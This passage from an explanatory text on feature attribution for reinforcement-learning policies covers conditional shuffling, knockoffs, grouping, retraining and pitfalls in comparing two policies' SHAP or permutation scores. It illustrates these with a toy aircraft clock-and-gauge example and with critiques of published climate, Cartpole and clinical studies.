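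Fisher and colleagues suggest another way to restrict the shuffling. The analyst predicts the feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors across rows and adds them back to the predictions. This keeps the new values closer to plausible ones, but they can fall outside the feature's range. A predicted fuel level of 2% with a shuffled error of −5 percentage points would give the aircraft a negative amount of fuel. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by converting the data first:

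1. Convert every value to the standard normal value at the same percentile.
2. Predict the converted feature from the other converted features and record the errors.
3. Shuffle the errors and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale by percentile.

For example, a prediction of 1.8 and a shuffled error of −0.5 add up to 1.3, the 90th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The row receives the value at the 90th percentile of the original column, so the new value cannot fall outside the recorded range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the altered rows have the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features.

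They also tested knockoffs, artificial copies of features. Statisticians use these copies to select relevant variables while limiting false discoveries. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of features and copies unchanged, so a copied clock reading must be consistent with the real gauge reading. To score the clock, the analyst replaces it with its copy and measures the change. In the aircraft's log, the only possible copy is identical to the original, so the score is again 0.

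Borgonovo and colleagues applied both methods to Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. For the linear models and neural networks, the scores of these two features fell to about 0.033, the correct value if a score should count only what a feature adds to the others. The forests' scores varied more. The simulation is a favourable test, though, because a Gaussian copula links x₁ and x₂, as the proofs require.

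They had less success with accumulated local effects, which measure how the output changes when a feature moves across a narrow interval around its real value. One score based on these effects was far from the correct values. Another gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as the three uncorrelated features with equal coefficients.

Real data may not satisfy the copula condition. In the Boston house-price regression, shuffling the converted errors cut the land-zoning score from about 220 to 0.72, while knockoffs cut it only to 54. In theory, the two methods should agree if the copula condition holds and the model predicts perfectly, so this gap is a reason not to rely on either score alone.

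For a neural network trained on the same data, the score for highway access was about four times as high with ordinary shuffling as with shuffling of the converted errors. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the difference as inflation from unrestricted shuffling. Some of it may instead reflect information that highway access shares with other features, since conditional shuffling removes both extrapolation and credit for shared information.

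### Replacing correlated inputs as one group

It can be easier to find a plausible replacement for several inputs than for one. If the cart's two positions and its velocity all come from the same log row, they are consistent with each other. Shuffling the clock and gauge together gave the pair a score of 1/2 under every policy. Treating them as a single player in the Shapley calculation also gives the pair 1/2 under every policy at (1, 1), with either marginal or conditional replacement.

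Grouping also reduces computation, since putting 20 inputs into five groups cuts the number of coalitions from 1,048,576 to 32. If the groups are independent of each other, marginal and conditional replacement give the same group scores.

A group's score doesn't show which of its inputs the policy uses, so it can't help a maintenance engineer decide whether an aircraft can fly with a faulty gauge. An analyst can divide the credit within the group afterwards, but this requires separating the inputs again, which brings back the original problem.

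Inputs that drift over time are correlated with the clock and with each other, so they are hard to divide into small, independent groups. Grouping all strongly correlated inputs could put most of the inputs in one group. A high score for that group would show only that the policy responds to something that changes during an episode. Groups based on the system's design, such as all the readings from one instrument, are easier to interpret, but they may still be correlated with each other.

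A group's Shapley value can also differ from the sum of its members' values. In the parliament example, each of the three parties had a Shapley value of 1/3. If the two large parties, A and B, merge, they can pass any vote without C. Their joint value becomes 1 instead of 2/3, and C's drops from 1/3 to 0. Changing a group may therefore change the scores of inputs outside it.

An analyst can also rewrite the inputs so that they are independent, which Chen and colleagues suggest for future work. For the aircraft, the new inputs could be the clock and the difference between the gauge and the clock. The difference is 0 throughout the log, so shuffling these inputs creates no implausible states. The clock then scores 1/2 and the difference 0 under every policy, including the gauge-only policy. If the analyst keeps the gauge and the difference instead, the gauge gets all the credit, so where the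 shared credit goes depends on the choice of inputs.

### Retraining without an input

An analyst can also train a new policy without one of the inputs and compare its return with the original policy's. The new policy has learned to act without that input, so the test needs no replacement values.

Retraining without an input shows whether the task needs that input, but not whether the original policy uses it. A new aircraft policy can follow the gauge if the clock is removed, and the clock if the gauge is removed, so neither removal reduces the return and both inputs score 0. The result is the same whether the original policy is clock-only, gauge-only or both-needed, because the test never runs the original on altered inputs. Engelhardt and colleagues' one-legged robot is a real example of this difference, since most of the inputs its trained policy needed were ones a new policy could do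 without.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues note that for predictive models, retraining is closely related to conditional replacement. If each retrained model were optimal, it would predict the conditional average for its subset of features. In practice, the retrained models are imperfect and unrelated to the original, so their errors affect the scores.

With a policy, the connection also depends on what the new policy learns to do. If it learns to copy the original's actions, it is a surrogate and approximates conditional replacement. If it learns to earn rewards, it may adopt a different strategy. Suppose the clock and gauge readings are both hidden. The conditional average sets the throttle halfway back throughout the flight, but a retrained policy might learn to keep it fully back if that is safer. Beechey and colleagues similarly note that retraining for reward solves a different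 problem if the original policy is not optimal or did not learn from rewards. They also warn that training may fail to converge when the agent can't observe enough of the state.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Two runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm can produce policies with different returns, so one run per input isn't enough. With 20 inputs and five runs for each, the analyst has to train 100 policies just to test removing one input at a time.

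Retraining without the fuel gauge is the right test for a designer who wants to know whether a future aircraft could do without one. But the result applies only to the conditions in training. If no tank ever leaks in the simulator, a policy without the gauge will appear to perform just as well as one with it.

The table below gives the scores of the clock-only policy in the original log, where the clock and gauge always agree. The Shapley values are for the state (1, 1).

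| Method | Question answered | Main failure | Clock and gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling, marginal Shapley values | Which inputs change this policy's output when they vary separately? | The scores depend on outputs at implausible inputs | 1/2 and 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | How much does each input reveal about the policy's actions? | Unused inputs can get credit, and the conditional averages are hard to estimate | 1/4 and 1/4 |
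| Conditional shuffling, knockoffs | How much does the policy's output depend on what an input adds to the others? | Inputs that duplicate each other all score close to 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Grouping | How much does the policy's output depend on the group as a whole? | The score can't show which member the policy uses | 1/2 for the pair |
| Retraining without the input | Can a new policy do the task without it? | The result doesn't describe the existing policy | No loss of return for either |

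## Comparing two policies with the same scores

Engineers often need to compare two policies, such as an autopilot and its update, to learn whether one relies more on a particular input. Scores that are too distorted to describe either policy alone might still be good enough for this comparison. If both policies receive the same altered inputs, an error that adds the same amount to both scores cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. A scale that always reads 50 grams too high still gives the correct difference in weight between two bags of flour.

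### When shared errors cancel

Shapley values with marginal replacement allow this kind of cancellation at a single state. If policies f and g receive the same mixed rows, the difference between their payoffs is the average of f − g over those rows. By the linearity axiom,

φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g) = φᵢ(f − g)

The difference between the two policies' Shapley values is therefore the Shapley value of the difference between their outputs. An implausible row on which both policies give the same output contributes nothing to this value.

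For example, the spike policy and a variant of it both output 10 at (1, 0), but at (0, 1) the spike policy outputs 0 and the variant outputs 1. Their Shapley values at (1, 1) are as follows.

| Policy | Clock | Gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | 2.75 | −2.25 |
| Variant | 2.5 | −2 |
| Difference | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The differences would be the same if both policies output 1,000 at (1, 0).

Comparing two policies' attributions does not cancel the effects of extrapolation if the policies extrapolate differently. The two neural networks described earlier fly identically, but the clock input has an attribution of 0.4 in one and 0.1 in the other. The difference of 0.3 comes entirely from how the networks respond to implausible inputs.

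The difference between two policies' scores can be noisier than either score alone. Suppose extrapolation adds an error with variance s² to each policy's Shapley value, and the two errors have correlation r. The error in the difference then has variance 2s²(1 − r), which is smaller than s² only if r is above 1/2. For example, the variance is 0.2s² when r = 0.9 and 2s² when r = 0. An autopilot and a lightly retrained copy probably extrapolate similarly, because most of their weights are nearly the same. Two networks trained from different starting weights may extrapolate differently, as Hooker and Mentch found in simulations.

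Using the same orderings and background rows for both policies can also reduce the sampling error. For clock-only and both-needed at (1, 1), the difference between the clock's credits in one pass has a variance of 7/16 with separate draws for each policy and 3/16 with shared draws. Shared draws increase the variance if the policies respond in opposite ways. The analyst can easily share draws by giving the software a single function that returns f(x) − g(x).

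Linearity also applies to return. If f earns a higher return than g, subtracting g's Shapley values from f's gives each input's contribution to the difference, excluding any difference that exists when every input is hidden. But errors are less likely to cancel, because once the two policies act differently, they reach different states and receive different inputs.

### Absolute values prevent the cancellation

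Permutation scores and mean absolute Shapley values are not linear, because both discard the sign of each change before averaging. The clock therefore gets the same score under the clock-only policy and its reverse, f = 1 − x₁, even though the two policies take opposite actions at every step.

Extrapolation errors that both policies share may also fail to cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose shuffling an input in one row should change policy A's action by 1 and policy B's by 0.5, but both networks add the same error of −10. The recorded changes are then −9 and −9.5, so the error makes B appear to respond more strongly than A in absolute terms. With squared changes, A's value minus B's is −9.25 instead of 0.75.

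The remedy is to subtract one policy's signed effects from the other's before taking absolute values. For feature permutation, the analyst shuffles an input, computes the signed change in each policy's action in each row, and averages the absolute difference between the two changes. For Shapley values, the analyst averages |φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g)| over the states. When the clock-only policy is compared with its reverse, both calculations give the clock a score of 1.

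The result shows which inputs the policies respond to differently, but not which policy relies on an input more. When the clock-only policy is compared with the both-needed policy, the clock and the gauge both score 1/4. Averaging the signed differences over the whole log wouldn't show this either, because signed Shapley values with marginal replacement average to zero when the log is also the background data. Beechey and colleagues prove a similar result for conditional replacement from the policy's own visited states. An analyst can instead average the signed differences over part of the log, such as the late rows, where they are 1/4 for the clock and −1/4 for the gauge.

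### A difference that no flight has shown

The score differences of 1/4 and −1/4 between clock-only and both-needed reflect a real difference in how the policies respond to some conditions outside the log. For example, if a tanker refuels the aircraft late in the flight, the aircraft is then at (1, 0), where clock-only throttles back fully and both-needed doesn't throttle back at all. An analyst could wrongly dismiss the score differences as an artefact because the two policies never act differently in the log.

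They didn't indicate which condition. Consider another policy, either-enough, which throttles back if it is late or if fuel is low.

| Policy | Action late with a full tank (1, 0) | Action early with low fuel (0, 1) | Clock's value at (1, 1) | Gauge's value at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock-only | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both-needed | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Either-enough | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

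Both-needed and either-enough have identical scores, including permutation scores, so clock-only's scores differ from each of theirs by the same amounts. Clock-only would act differently from both-needed if the aircraft were refuelled late, and differently from either-enough if there were a leak early in the flight. In each test it would act the same as the other policy, so both-needed and either-enough act differently from each other in both. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that two policies would behave alike in new conditions.

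A difference in scores is best treated as a hypothesis, and the analyst can test it by creating the new conditions in a simulator. With more inputs, the test may not confirm the hypothesis even if the scores were computed correctly. For example, refuelling also makes the aircraft heavier, so if weight is an input, the policy will receive a full tank and a high weight. A mixed row might have paired the full tank with the low weight of an aircraft late in its flight.

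### One policy, two logs

Researchers often run each policy separately and score it on its own log, so differences between the scores depend on the logs as well as the policies. Suppose both policies are f = x, but x has a variance of 1 in log A and 4 in log B, perhaps because the weather was rougher. The squared permutation score, 2b² Var(x) with b = 1, is 2 on log A and 8 on log B. One policy appears to rely four times as much on x, although the two are identical. Their mean absolute Shapley values also differ, at 0.80 and 1.60 if x is normally distributed.

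Using separate logs can also hide a real difference between policies. A policy that corrects deviations weakly may let them grow, which increases the spread of x in its log. Suppose a strong policy with b = 1 produced log A and a weak policy with b = 1/2 produced log B.

| Policy | Score on log A | Score on log B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (b = 1) | 2 | 8 |
| Weak (b = 1/2) | 0.5 | 2 |

Each policy scores 2 on its own log. When the analyst scores both policies on both logs, the strong policy's score is four times the weak policy's in each column, where the states are the same. Comparing scores within a row shows the effect of changing the log.

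If the policies aren't linear, the two columns may disagree, because one policy can rely more on an input in log A's states and the other in log B's. Each policy's log also contains states that are unfamiliar to the other policy, even before shuffling. Pooling the logs would hide both effects, and shuffling across the pool could create more implausible inputs by combining values from the two policies' flights.

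To compare two policies by their Shapley values, both the explained states and the background data must be the same for each policy. In a linear policy, an input's Shapley value is b(x − x̄), where b is the input's coefficient and x̄ is its mean in the background data. For the policy f = x at x = 1, the input's Shapley value is therefore 1 if the background mean is 0, but 0 if the background mean is 1.

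The problem returns if the analyst draws conditional replacements from each policy's own visited states, even when explaining the same state for both policies. When the clock and gauge always agree, the clock-only policy has conditional values of 1/4 and 1/4 at (1, 1). If flights started with different amounts of fuel, so that the two readings were independent, the same policy would have values of 1/2 for the clock and 0 for the gauge. Using one shared set of states for both policies restores linearity. But if those states came from the original log, the difference in values would be 0 for every pair of aircraft policies, including pairs that would act differently after refuelling.

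Sometimes an analyst wants to measure the effect of a new log. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares explanations of a model's predictions on its training data and on new data, and calls a change between them explanation shift. The comparison doesn't require labels for the new data. In experiments on synthetic and real data, explanation shift was a more sensitive indicator of changes in a model's behaviour than shifts in the data distributions. This makes it useful for monitoring one policy over time, but the result doesn't apply to two policies with separate logs, where a shift could come from either the policies or the states.

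Comparing distributions of scores can fail to distinguish two policies, even on a shared log. Mougan Navarro also tests whether a classifier can tell two social groups apart by their explanations. If an analyst used this test on clock-only and its reverse, the classifier could do no better than guess, because under both policies the clock's Shapley value is 1/2 in half the rows and −1/2 in the other half. To tell the policies apart, the classifier would also need the state that goes with each score.

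### How scores vary between runs

Even with one shared log, two training runs of the same algorithm can produce different scores. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can have all three of the following properties:

- It is faithful, so it reflects how each model uses its inputs.
- It is stable, so retraining the model doesn't change it.
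- It is complete, so it ranks every pair of inputs without ties.

The proof assumes that training can produce models for which the same two inputs have opposite orders of importance. This can happen with the aircraft's log, since one training run might produce clock-only and another gauge-only. A faithful ranking must put the clock first for one and the gauge first for the other. A stable ranking must use the same order for both. Only a tie avoids this conflict, and a tie makes the ranking incomplete.

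Caraker and colleagues found unstable scores in 68% of 77 public datasets, which they consider a lower bound because their survey had limited power to detect instability. When two collinear inputs have equal roles, the order of their scores can reverse in half of all retrainings. The size of the imbalance between the scores depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one after another, the first tree uses one input to capture much of the shared signal, so later trees tend to use the other input less. In Caraker and colleagues' idealized version of this process, the ratio between the two scores is 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 5.3 at a correlation of ρ = 0.9. In random forests, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

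Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the impossibility theorem, but it can't check whether a particular policy's training satisfies the theorem's assumption. The theorem matters when an engineer compares one run of algorithm A with one run of algorithm B and attributes the difference in scores to the algorithms, because two runs of A might have differed just as much. It doesn't imply that the scores of one trained policy are wrong. If the deployed autopilot uses the clock, a high clock score describes it correctly even if another run would have used the gauge.

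Caraker and colleagues propose testing whether a ranking is stable by training at least five models. The analyst subtracts one input's score from the other's in each model, then divides the average difference by its standard error. Suppose the clock's score minus the gauge's is 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.1 in five models. The average is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the standard error is 0.11, so the ratio is 0.88. This is below their threshold of 1.96, so the ranking counts as unstable. With only five models, the usual t-test threshold would be stricter, at 2.78.

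They also recommend averaging the scores of many models, and report that with at least 25 models the order reversed in less than 1% of cases. Inputs with equal roles then come out tied. Their formula for the number of models is 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the true gap between the scores and σ is the standard deviation of the gap across models. If we take the estimates from the five runs above as the true values, the formula gives 18 models. An average over 18 policies describes the training algorithm, but not necessarily any policy it produces. If half the runs produced clock-only policies and half produced gauge-only policies, the clock and gauge would both average 1/4, although each policy uses only one of them.

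Scores can also vary without retraining. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the random seed used in training from the seed that selects the background rows. In one example, a model confidently rejects a loan application, and two SHAP runs on the same model and applicant produce lists of the top three features with none in common.

Hwang and colleagues used four datasets, several types of model and 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP tutorials. They varied the training seed and the background seed five times each, keeping the other fixed. On the datasets with 392 and 988 rows, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did. On the two with about 45,000 rows, the background mattered more. Some of this variation may come from KernelSHAP's random choice of coalitions, which the background seed didn't control.

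They also found that the distance between two sets of scores can be small even when the ranking changes. If one run scores the clock at 0.10 and the gauge at 0.09, and a second run reverses these scores, each score changes by only 0.01 but the top input is different. Choosing background rows by clustering reduced the variation between runs, but the scores could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. This qualifies Engelhardt and colleagues' recommendation of clustering, which they based on comparison with a background of 1,000 rows rather than a full log.

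These are prediction models, and neither study measures how often policy comparisons go wrong. But an analyst can estimate the same two sources of variation for a policy by scoring it twice with different background rows and by scoring two training runs of the same algorithm. A difference between algorithms that is no larger than these variations is not good evidence that the algorithms differ.

### Conditions for a usable comparison

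The arguments so far lead to several requirements, some for any comparison and others only for certain claims.

- Use the same inputs, units and coding for both policies. An extra input can take credit from inputs that were already there.
- Use the same states, background rows, orderings and shuffles. If each policy has its own log, score both policies on both logs.
- Record outputs with the same meaning and on the same scale. Expressing one policy's throttle setting as a percentage and the other's as a fraction multiplies the first policy's scores by 100, or by 10,000 if the analyst squares the changes.
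- Check that the policies had similar training coverage, so that an altered row doesn't require only one of them to extrapolate.
- Compare several training runs of each algorithm if the claim is about the algorithms.
- Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes, as for a single policy, and recomputing the difference between the two policies' scores each time.
- Test the predicted difference by changing the input while each policy runs.

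Both policies also have to be scored with the same method, including the same rule for replacing inputs. If they are scored in different papers with different methods, a difference in their scores may come from the methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that applied six explanation methods to the same predictions and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between the explanations. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report such choices.

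When actions are discrete, it is better to score the probability of the same action under both policies. If the analyst instead scores the probability of whichever action each policy prefers, the scores for one policy may explain turning left and those for the other turning right. Converting scores to shares of the total removes differences in scale, but it can create misleading changes. If the clock and gauge each score 0.2 under one policy and 0.2 and 0.1 under another, the clock's share rises from 50% to 67%, although its score has not changed.

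The number of training runs limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose an engineer trains five policies with each algorithm and compares the clock's ten scores. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, and all would be equally likely if the algorithm made no difference. The most extreme result, in which every score from one algorithm exceeds every score from the other, can occur in two ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

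| Runs per algorithm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With three training runs per algorithm, this test cannot reach the usual 5% level. Testing 20 inputs with a simple correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which takes at least six runs per algorithm. These minimums apply to claims about algorithms. An engineer choosing between two finished autopilots doesn't need to train more, because the comparison is only about those two.

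### Climate policies with similar success

Several published comparisons of policies use SHAP, but few meet these conditions. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf, 2022) trained four kinds of agent on a simple model of the climate and the economy. The inputs were atmospheric carbon, economic output and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. At each step the agent could slow economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, do both or do neither. Two agents (DQN and DuelDDQN) choose the action with the highest predicted return. The other two (A2C and PPO) have one network that chooses actions and another that predicts return.

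Wolf collected 2,000 states by running the trained agents and used 500 of them for the SHAP values. High carbon increased the predicted return for DQN and DuelDDQN but reduced it for A2C and PPO. Wolf describes the agents' interpretations of the environment as extremely diverse, although the agents reached a sustainable future about equally often.

This comparison has three weaknesses. The states came from the agents' own runs, so agents scored on their own states would each have a different log. The agents also predict different quantities, because DQN estimates the return from the best available actions, while A2C and PPO estimate the return from their own, sometimes random, actions. Finally, Wolf trained each agent with three seeds, but the plots don't show how the SHAP values vary between seeds.

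Wolf also reports each agent's predicted return on the same grid of starting states, without altering any inputs. The agents look more alike in this result, as all four predicted the highest returns where carbon and economic output were both low. The SHAP values might still be correct for later states, where the networks may respond differently. They might also reflect different ways of dividing credit between carbon and the variables that change with it. Scoring all four agents on one shared set of states would help to distinguish these explanations.

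Wolf also scored the networks that choose actions in A2C and PPO. Low economic output was important for A2C and high economic output for PPO. Wolf suggests that A2C learned to avoid low output because it often hit the economic limit during its slow training. But Wolf recorded the network's strongest preference, whichever action that was, so the scores can't show that the two agents have opposite reasons for the same action.

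In a further experiment, the agents also received each variable's rate of change as an input. These new inputs had high SHAP values, especially for the action networks of A2C and PPO. Adding them raised A2C's success rate during training from 12% to 32%, but PPO's fell from 60% to 39%, probably because Wolf had tuned PPO's settings for the original inputs. A high score for a new input therefore doesn't show that adding it helped the agent.

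The study supports the claim that the networks' SHAP patterns differed in the sampled states, but it doesn't establish that the agents achieved similar results for different reasons.

### Two groups and one network

Mandyam, Laudanski and colleagues (2021), in *Nested Policy Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more controlled comparison. In the Cartpole task, an agent balances a pole by pushing a cart to the left or right. They added a second version in which a constant force pushes the cart to the left. A single model predicts the return of each action in both versions:

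f(s, a, z) = g_shared(s, a) + z × g_extra(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and z is 0 in the ordinary version and 1 in the version with the added force. Each policy chooses the action with the higher predicted return. Both policies therefore take the same inputs and produce outputs on the same scale, and much of their extrapolation comes from the shared part.

Mandyam and colleagues computed SHAP values separately on samples from each version. The inputs had the same order of importance in both, with cart position first and the action last. They write in the text that cart position had much larger values in the version with the added force, but in the figure caption they describe the sizes as similar and the values as shifted to the right. They interpret the difference as the policy compensating for the force. But the force also changes where the cart goes, so the same function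 could have different SHAP values in the two sets of samples.

As a negative control, the study randomly assigned samples from one version of the task to two groups and trained the model as before. The two groups had the same ranking of inputs, so the method doesn't produce different rankings merely because the samples have different labels. But random assignment also gives both groups the same distribution of states, so the control can't rule out that the original difference in rankings came from different states.

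The model's two predictions differ by exactly g_extra, which makes a better test easy. An analyst could compute the Shapley values of g_extra for samples from both versions. By linearity, these equal the differences between the two predictions' Shapley values at the same state and background. To explain the policy's choices, it would be better still to score the predicted return of pushing right minus that of pushing left, because cart position could raise both predicted returns equally and get a high score without affecting which way the agent pushes.

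The same problem appears in the paper's hospital data, which cover 123 patients with kidney disease and 400 without. The model recommends potassium doses. Potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, had higher SHAP values in the kidney patients. Mandyam and colleagues conclude that the policy for these patients relies more on the two measurements. But they note that kidney patients tend to have higher creatinine and fluctuating electrolytes such as potassium. Wider variation alone can raise the SHAP values of an unchanged policy.

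Another experiment in the paper provides stronger evidence that the policies respond differently to the same measurements. Mandyam and colleagues varied potassium and creatinine over a grid, kept the other inputs fixed and recorded the recommended dose for each group. The model recommended higher doses for kidney patients, especially at low potassium levels. Some combinations on the grid may be implausible, and the test doesn't show whether the doses are good for patients.

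### Learned policies and clinicians

Medical researchers often use SHAP to compare a learned policy with that of clinicians. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* studies a sedative used in intensive care. The learned policy and the clinicians' policy both relied mainly on the patient's oxygen supply, heart rate, temperature and platelet count. After these four, the clinicians' policy gave the most weight to propofol, another sedative, and the learned policy to bilirubin, a measure of liver function. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* reports that airway pressure was the most important input for both policies, but that the learned policy made more use of other measurements, such as how long the patient had gone without breathing. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients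 with sepsis using reinforcement learning* also applies SHAP to a learned policy and a clinician policy.

Comparing a learned policy with clinicians' decisions using SHAP requires a model of what the clinicians do, because SHAP has to run each policy on altered inputs. The model's scores can differ from the clinicians' own reasons. For example, a doctor may respond to a patient's appearance, which is not in the records, and measurements that correlate with it will get the credit in the model. Scoring both policies on the same patient records avoids the problem of comparing scores from two different logs. However, the learned policy might treat patients differently from the clinicians, leading those patients into states that the records don't cover.

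These results support modest claims, such as that the same inputs rank highest for the models of both policies. Whether propofol or bilirubin ranks fifth is less certain, because that could change between training runs if either correlates with other inputs. The dexmedetomidine study also used principal component analysis to replace correlated inputs with uncorrelated combinations, and scored those. By these scores, the clinicians' policy prioritized painkillers and sedatives, while the learned policy prioritized drugs that stimulate the heart and circulation. Differences between such combinations may be more reliable than differences between single drugs, although uncorrelated combinations can still depend on each other.

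### Rankings that agree

Agreement between policies should also be checked against chance. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scored the inputs of agents that defend a computer network, each trained against a different attacker or with a different design. For every agent, information about which machines the attacker had accessed ranked first, information about the attacker's scans second and the agent's previous action last. Three random rankings of three inputs would all agree only once in 36 times, so the pattern is probably not chance.

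The researchers also removed inputs and measured the agents' performance. Removing the previous action clearly reduced performance, although that input ranked last in importance for every agent. The study therefore supports the claim that the agents share an order of importance, but an engineer who used that order to choose which input to discard would have made them all worse.

Qian and colleagues compared three Ms. Pac-Man agents, one of which always took the same action. That agent's negligible scores don't show that it would ignore the same inputs in the states the other two visited.

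No published study seems to have applied both feature permutation and Shapley values to the same two policies. Such a study would show whether the methods agree on how the policies differ. Even if they agreed, both could be wrong because of the same extrapolation error, so the researchers would also need to test the policies under changed conditions.

### Comparing actions directly

An analyst can also compare what the policies do without scoring their inputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) explains an agent by comparing its policy with a baseline policy at important decision points, which an algorithm selects from a large pool of candidate states. This shows where the policies act differently, but the analyst still has to work out which inputs cause the difference.

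The comparison also depends on the choice of candidate states. If the pool contains only states from the aircraft's log, the clock-only and both-needed policies choose the same action at every decision point. Adding states from simulated flights with late refuelling reveals the difference without computing any Shapley values.
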